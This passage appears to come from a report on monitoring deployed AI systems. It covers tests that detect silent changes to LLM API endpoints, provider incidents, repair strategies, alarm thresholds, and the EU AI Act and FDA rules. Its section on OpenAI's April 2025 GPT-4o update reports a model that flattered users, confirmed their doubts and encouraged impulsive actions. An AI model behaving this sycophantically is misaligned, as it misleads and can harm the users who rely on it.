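With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantization and for watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text). In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models from nine providers, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released, some by more than an entirely different model would have.

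*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the same test was much worse at detecting quantization of smaller models. It detected less than 20% of cases, usually close to the 5% expected from false alarms alone. Different serving software could also trigger the test when the model was the same. That is a false alarm for a customer who suspects fraud, but not for one whose software depends on the exact form of the answers.

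A dishonest provider could also recognise test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, reduce this risk by avoiding request patterns that a provider could detect. According to *DiFR* (2025), the method takes one answer per prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from an authentic copy of the model, then ranks the endpoint's answer by how likely the copy was to produce it. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The operator must be able to run the authentic copy, which rules out models whose weights are secret.

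*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuous monitor that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and compares embeddings of the answers with an earlier set. It combines the results over time with e-values, the betting method described earlier, so that false alarms don't accumulate with repeated checks. In trials on the researchers' own server, the monitor detected a new model, a new version, quantization and new serving software at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a small reduction in randomness.

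### Testing the probabilities of one token

A sampled answer contains little information about the probabilities behind it. If a model's chance of starting with "Yes" falls from 60% to 58%, an operator needs thousands of answers to notice. Some endpoints return the probabilities themselves, as logarithms, for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use these in a test that needs almost no text:

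1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token of output, with its log probabilities. Repeat this ten times.
2. Do the same later.
3. Average each token's log probability within each set of ten. If a response omits a token that others include, use the lowest value in that response.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences. The result is S.
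5. Run a permutation test, as described earlier, on the 20 responses. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the original.

Suppose the interface returns only two tokens. The average for "Yes" fell from −0.50 last week to −0.70 now, and the average for "No" rose from −1.20 to −0.90. S is then (0.20 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.25. If only one in 1,000 random splits gives an S of 0.25 or more, the model or the system serving it has very probably changed.

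To measure sensitivity, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark of 290 slightly altered models. They started from five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned them, removed some of their weights or added noise. The table gives each method's AUC, which here is the chance that it scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, and the price of hourly checks at GPT-4.1's rates.

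| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Samples of answers, compared by MMD | 0.670 | $146 |

The one-token test's lead over the algebra questions is small, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Its larger advantages are that it costs about a thousandth as much as the other methods and detects much smaller changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions needed one in 16 and the answer samples one in two. It could also detect a single step of fine-tuning, in which the model learns from one example.

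All three methods did poorly at detecting changes made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute and trains a small add-on to the model. In one model, a LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as an ordinary fine-tuning step.

### Unexplained changes in the field

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable.

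The researchers counted a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. Changes as small as those in TinyChange would rarely qualify, so the researchers probably missed many subtle changes beyond the 37 they counted.

No provider confirmed what had happened. Two didn't reply, and two declined to share details, though one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes was probably superficial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed.

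The method's main limitation is access. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also block requests for very short outputs, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. A test of the first token can also miss a change that appears only later in an answer, such as a tendency to stop sooner.

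### When the provider hides the probabilities

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from the tokens alone. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which a model's two likeliest first tokens are almost exactly tied. A model gives each token i a score z_i and picks it with probability

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

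T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice of token is. Suppose two tokens are tied, so each comes up half the time, and an update raises one token's score by 0.01. At T = 1, that token's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would be very hard to detect. At T = 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99%.

The operator therefore sets the temperature as low as possible, sends many very short prompts three times each, and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The operator then records fifty answers to each of five such prompts as a reference. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt. If two first tokens are still equally likely, the model will give the same one all three times in a quarter of checks, so this result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. It would happen on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

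On a wider version of TinyChange, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only answers scored 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The researchers found border inputs on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints.

They also monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI, the provider of one of these endpoints, recorded the cause in its public change log. On 29 January 2026, it redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

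### A change is not yet a loss

None of these tests measures whether answers have become better or worse. Garcia-Lorite and Merino make the same point about distances between sets of answers, which give the size of a change but can't show whether it is desirable. When Leshin and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm about the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched to another hardware supplier. The alarm was correct, but it did not show that the answers had become worse.

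Some endpoints are persistently unstable. In November 2025, nearly every check of one model at the provider DeepInfra registered as a change, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, was completely stable. Leshin and colleagues warn that providers may spread requests over different machines, which makes it harder to distinguish a change from constant instability.

A sensible approach is to run a cheap test every hour and grade answers to a fixed test set when the cheap test raises an alarm. The operator should still grade some answers on a regular schedule, because the cheap test can miss a fault that affects few requests.

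### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

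The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because, if people tend to reward agreement, their ratings will favour a flattering model both in training and in the trial.

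OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for two days and concluded on Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night as a quick remedy. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not actively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to announce small updates too. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback.

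### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, Claude's answers became worse for some users although Anthropic had not meant to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults:

- From 5 August, the system sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long texts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load.
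- From 25 August, a wrong setting sometimes made unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could turn up in an English answer.
- Also in late August, new code exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The system sometimes dropped the likeliest next token from consideration.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.

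Anthropic's benchmarks did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

An outside monitor could easily have missed the misrouting too. When the fault affected 0.8% of traffic, there was only an 8% chance that at least one of ten separate test requests would reach a wrong server. At the 16% peak, the chance was 83%, but typically only one or two of the ten answers would have come from such a server. Some users fared much worse than average because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

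Anthropic fixed the routing, undid the other two changes and replaced the fast, approximate method of picking likely tokens with an exact one. It also added tests for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive quality tests and committed to running such tests continuously on the live service.

### Claude Code in 2026

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 came from changes to the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two causes besides the instruction to be less wordy. One was a lower default amount of reasoning, which Anthropic introduced on 4 March to make the tool faster. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly weaker results, and it told users about the change, but many disliked the trade-off. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

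The other cause was a bug. From 26 March to 10 April, sessions that had been idle for more than an hour lost most of their earlier reasoning at every new turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic did not catch the bug in code reviews, automated tests or use by its own staff, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce.

The instruction to be less wordy had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to these instructions, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the public version.

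Customers who reached the models directly, without Claude Code, were unaffected, so a monitor that sent test prompts straight to those models would have found nothing wrong. To detect such faults, an operator has to run tests through the same product its users use, including long sessions with pauses.

### Pinning a version and losing it

Many providers let customers pin a version by requesting a model under a dated or numbered name that the provider promises to keep stable. This often works. For example, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues detected no change in OpenAI's GPT-4o version of 6 August 2024 between June and December 2025. But the hardware and serving software can still change under a pinned name, and sometimes the model does too. The Mistral model that Together AI redirected had a version number in its name, and a week earlier the company had redirected a dated version of a DeepSeek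 model to its successor.

Pinned versions also expire. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticized OpenAI in 2023 for keeping old versions for only a few months. Facchini expects the problem to persist because competition over capability and cost gives providers reasons to keep retraining, redirecting and retiring models. An old audit result doesn't show whether the model it describes is still available. *Silent Updates* (2026) raises the same concern about compliance documents, which may describe a different model from the one in service.

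A model's retirement is easier to plan for than a silent change because providers announce it, as *AI Assurance* (2026) points out. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that customers treat a new model like any other software update and test it on their own tasks before adopting it. The tax assistant's operator should do this while both versions are still available, and save many answers from the old one. A new model often needs a new prompt as well, and *AI Assurance* considers changing both at once the riskiest kind of change. Testing the new model with the old prompt first helps separate the two effects.

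An operator who downloads a model with public weights and runs it privately can keep using it after a provider retires it. This requires suitable computers, and Gao and colleagues note that most users of the largest Llama model have to rely on outside providers because of its size. A private copy's answers may also change, since Leshin and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm when they changed only the software that ran the model.

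## What operators do after an alarm

An alarm shows that the data have probably changed, but not why. The operator has to find out, because each cause needs a different repair. Rolling back the tax assistant's model wouldn't help with a new tax law, and retraining it wouldn't fix a broken database. It makes sense to start with cheap checks that can end the investigation early:

1. Rule out a fault in the measurements. The operator looks for fields that suddenly contain zeros or blanks, compares the logs with what users actually sent, and checks that nobody has replaced the embedding model or the LLM judge.
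2. Find the affected segment. If nearly all of the change comes from one user group, topic or app version, there is much less to investigate.
3. Identify the source. The operator lists recent releases and document updates, then replays old questions. Different answers suggest a change in the system. If the answers are the same but an expert now marks some of them wrong, the right answers have changed.
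4. Estimate the harm by grading a random sample of recent answers from the segment and comparing the loss with the tolerance.
5. Choose a response, and test it on recent cases before releasing it.

If the harm could be severe, the operator should limit it before finishing the diagnosis. OpenAI did this when a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users too much, changing the system prompt before it restored the old model.

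### Matching the repair to the cause

| What the operator finds | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is more common, but its cases look the same | Label shift | Recalibrate with the new rate |
| Many users belong to a group that was rare at launch | Covariate shift | Collect graded examples, and restrict use until then |
| Old answers are now wrong | Concept drift | Update the documents or rules, or retrain on new labels |
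| Old questions get worse answers after a release | Bad release | Roll back |
| Fields are blank or out of date | Data fault | Repair the data pipeline |

Recalibration takes the least work of these repairs because the prior-odds correction needs only the new base rate. But the correction is wrong if the cases themselves have changed, so the operator should check some recent outcomes before applying it.

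After a tax rule changes, the operator of an assistant that retrieves tax guidance can add the updated document the same day. They should also remove the old version, because the search may still return it, and correct the answer key for the fixed test set.

The operator has to decide when the assistant is good enough for a new group of users. Suppose the operator stops it from answering landlords until fewer than 10% of its answers to them are wrong. In the meantime, the assistant drafts answers that only a tax adviser sees and grades. Priye and colleagues calculate that if the true error rate is 5%, the adviser needs to grade 179 answers for an 80% chance of confirming that the rate is below 10%. Confirming this for five groups at once takes 287 graded answers per group.

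A rollback works only if the operator has kept the old model, its instructions and its documents together. If the provider has retired the old model, the operator needs a different fallback, such as sending the affected questions to a person.

### Estimating what each repair is worth

Several faults can occur at once, and the most visible one isn't always the most harmful. Leest and colleagues (October 2026) propose a way to estimate, without recent labels, a model's current performance and how much repairing one fault would improve it. Their method separates changes in the users from changes in how the data pipeline records those users, which reweighting alone can't tell apart.

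Their method, counterfactual model testing, recreates current conditions on old labelled cases:

1. The operator finds out from the pipeline's own records what broke and how often. For example, a lookup may have failed for half of all requests.
2. Software breaks the same share of the old cases in the same way.
3. It reweights the old cases to match the current users, using only data that the fault did not affect.
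4. It runs the deployed model on the altered cases and scores the results against the known labels. The score is the estimate of current performance.
5. It repeats the test with one fault undone. The difference between the two scores is the estimated gain from that repair.

In symbols, with V for performance, G for the current users and M for the current state of the pipeline:

gain from repairing fault j = V(G, M without fault j) − V(G, M)

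Suppose the tax assistant looks up each user's last return, and the lookup starts failing for half of all requests. Without the return, accuracy drops from 95% to 93% for employees and from 70% to 50% for self-employed people. With half the lookups failing, average accuracy is 94% for employees and 60% for self-employed people.

| Mix of users (employees/self-employed) | Lookup half broken | Lookup repaired | Gain |
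|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20, as at launch | 87.2% | 90% | 2.8 points |
| 40/60, as now | 73.6% | 80% | 6.4 points |

An operator who tested the repair on the launch data without reweighting would estimate its benefit at less than half the true size, and might delay the repair.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on twelve public datasets with differences in population and on three that run over time, covering cancelled music subscriptions, trip durations and loan defaults. They added the faults themselves, so they knew the true effect of each. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, multiplied by 100, when data went missing.

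| Estimate | Twelve datasets | Cancellations | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing changed | 4.81 | 11.21 | 2.90 |
| Reweight only | 3.99 | 9.87 | 3.45 |
| Recreate the fault and reweight | 2.63 | 6.84 | 3.39 |

The combined method usually did best, though not for loan defaults, and its estimates for cancellations were still off by almost 7 points. Its estimates of the gain from a repair were closer, probably because any error that affects both scores cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. For cancellations with missing data, the gain estimates were off by 1.55 points, compared with 2.36 without reweighting.

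A longer illustration followed the cancellation model for twelve weeks with five added faults and labels that arrived 37 days late. In week 6, a join that adds user profiles failed for a large share of customers, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a changed payment table would have helped most. In week 9, the best repair was to correct the currency units. The combined method identified this repair, but without reweighting it appeared slightly harmful. By week 12, refreshing out-of-date activity data would have lowered the F1 score because the model would have missed more cancellations.

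The method did not detect a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled for unknown reasons. It assumes that customers who look alike in the unaffected data are still equally likely to cancel, so it can't detect concept drift. The main experiments also gave the method a full list of the faults present. When four faults occurred together, the estimates got worse as the list included fewer of them. Leest and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on real incidents, where finding the faults may take most of the effort. For now, its estimates are most useful for deciding which repair to try first.

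### When retraining makes matters worse

Retraining a model on recent data can introduce errors if the model's own outputs have shaped that data. Suppose 40 of every 100 hospital patients with a certain warning sign would deteriorate without early treatment, compared with 15 of every 100 patients without the sign. A model flags the patients with the sign, doctors treat them early, and only 10 of every 100 deteriorate. The records now show a 10% risk with the sign and a 15% risk without it. A model retrained on these records would rank the flagged patients as the safer group. If doctors then stopped treating them early, 40 of every 100 would deteriorate.

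To an operator who looked only at outcomes, the original model would also appear to have drifted and become overconfident, since it predicted a 40% risk and only 10% of the patients deteriorated, although it was working as intended. To avoid this mistake, the hospital has to record which patients received treatment because of an alert. In low-stakes uses, such as product recommendations, an operator can also hide the model's output for a small random share of cases to see what happens without it, but doing this to patients at risk of sepsis would usually be unethical.

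A similar problem arises when an assistant learns from answers that users accepted. If employees keep accepting last year's answers after the tax rule changes, training on them will reinforce the error.

Retraining during a data fault is also risky. If the lookup of past returns is broken, the model may learn to predict without them and continue to do so after the repair. A model retrained on a few unusual weeks, such as the first weeks of the pandemic, may do worse once conditions return to normal.

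Before releasing a retrained model, the operator should compare it with the old one, separately for each important group, on recent cases that people have labelled independently. The operator should also check for new errors on cases the old model got right, since users have learned to trust the system on those cases.

### Setting the threshold from costs

The cost of investigating an alarm should influence how easily the monitor raises one. Take the daily test described earlier, in which a harmful change moves the result by two standard errors. The tax assistant's operator makes four estimates:

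- A false alarm costs $1,000 in staff time.
- Each day of undetected harm costs $1,500, from 100 extra wrong answers at $15 each.
- If the monitor misses a shift for 30 days, somebody else notices it, and finding and contacting everyone affected costs another $20,000.
- Two harmful shifts occur each year.

If the test uses significance level a, the expected cost per year is:

365 × a × $1,000 + 2 × (days of harm × $1,500 + chance of a miss × $20,000)

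| Significance level | False alarms per year | Days of harm per shift | Chance of a miss | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 1.9 | almost 0 | $24,100 |
| 1% | 3.7 | 3.5 | almost 0 | $14,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 9.7 | 4% | $31,300 |
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 20 | 41% | $76,900 |

Of these four levels, 1% is the cheapest. It would still be the cheapest if harmful shifts came anywhere from once every two years to six times a year, so the operator needs only a rough estimate of how often they happen. The cost of a false alarm matters more. If automatic checks cut that cost to $100, the 5% level would be cheaper than the 1% level.

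### Alarm fatigue

The calculation assumes that staff investigate every alarm. At the 5% level, about nine in ten alarms are false, and people who learn this tend to stop checking them, as Meta's engineers did when they silenced their data alerts. If staff investigated only half of the alarms, the average delay would double to almost four days, longer than if they investigated every alarm at the 1% level. They would also still investigate nine false alarms a year, compared with four at the 1% level.

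To reduce the number of alarms, operators can group those with a common cause and interrupt staff only when the estimated harm exceeds the tolerance. The rest can go into a weekly summary. It also helps to record what each alarm led to, because a rule that has never prompted a repair probably needs a different threshold. Leest and colleagues suggest building their tests into existing data tools, so that an alert about a fault could also show how much the fault harms the model.

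### When the developer and the user are different organisations

The organisation that can repair a system often can't tell whether it works. Epic could change its sepsis model, but hospitals had the data on patients' outcomes and could switch off the alerts. The hospital with the AI scribe had to use clinicians' edits to infer what the vendor's update had changed.

Rao and colleagues list who should monitor, and how often, as open questions in the field. A contract can settle much of this for a particular system by requiring the developer to announce updates in advance and keep the old version available for a time, and by requiring the customer to grade a sample of outputs and report errors. It should also name someone who can switch the system off without waiting for the other side to agree.

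### What to tell users, and when

A warning on a single case alerts the user to check that answer. It suits covariate shift, where the question itself is unusual. A system-wide notice alerts everyone to a problem that software can't detect case by case, such as the change in the tax rule.

A useful notice gives the affected topic, the dates and what users should do. The tax assistant's operator could write: "Between 6 and 20 April, answers about the employee travel deduction used last year's limit. Please check any figure you received. Other topics are unaffected." This is better than a general warning that the assistant may make mistakes, which could lead people to reject good answers too, as in Li and colleagues' experiment.

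The operator should notify users once it has confirmed the harm and worked out who is affected, without waiting for the repair. It shouldn't announce every alarm, because at the 5% level users would receive 18 false warnings a year and soon ignore them. If a wrong answer could injure someone, though, it is safer to pause the feature and explain why before the investigation is complete.

People who have already acted on a wrong answer need a direct message, if the operator can identify them from the logs. The operators of any other software that uses the model's output also need to know.

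Operators should notify users again after the repair. Otherwise, users may stay as cautious as the players in the betting game did. Operators should also replace any outdated published accuracy figure, preferably with a separate figure for each group.

### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts the main monitoring duty on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name. *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the system, or from other sources. Providers must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, and must include a monitoring plan in its technical documentation.

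Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires monitoring in proportion to the risks, but sets no drift test, alarm threshold or schedule. The European Commission's *Recital 155* says one purpose of this monitoring is to let providers take corrective action in time. *EU AI Act · Article 72*, an unofficial guide from Agent Liability EU, says a deployer who substantially modifies a system takes on the full monitoring duty.

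The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, which covers Article 72 |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | Main high-risk rules start for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
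| 2 August 2028 | Main high-risk rules start for AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices |

The regulation postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements for those systems, but not the monitoring duty in Article 72. In December 2026 that duty is formally in force, while the requirements that providers are supposed to check compliance with are not. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists the duty as applying to AI in Annex I products since 2 August 2026. Others could argue that it has little practical effect until the main rules start. Either way, providers have a reason to begin now, because they can't later collect a reference sample from today.

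Systems already on the market when the main rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A provider whose old system has drifted might therefore put off a major redesign to correct the drift, because the redesign would bring the system under the full rules. Whether ordinary retraining counts as a significant design change is open to interpretation.

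### The FDA and pre-approved changes

In the United States, manufacturers may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they change an AI system that counts as a medical device, which can slow the response to drift. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how manufacturers can get changes approved in advance. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it can include a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

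A plan could, for example, cover retraining an image model for new scanners, with a test that every new version must pass. But it can't anticipate every kind of drift, and Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still require a new application. A hospital facing an unexpected shift may therefore have to switch a device off while it waits for a repair, as Michigan did with its sepsis alerts.

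The FDA's advice on monitoring is less settled. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on the whole life of AI devices, in which it says manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after release, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is a priority for fiscal year 2027, along with drafting advice on generative AI. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on generative devices, including on how to monitor them.

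In a separate consultation, the FDA asked how to detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs, and what should trigger further assessment, according to MedTech Dive. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that manufacturers responded by urging the agency to rely on existing quality rules, such as those on customer feedback and complaints. These rules are familiar, and relying on them would avoid duplicate paperwork, but complaints alone would be a weak check on a device whose accuracy slowly declines.

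The FDA may also start to collect evidence itself. It has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, and Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the agency has awarded a contract for a system to track how such devices perform after release.
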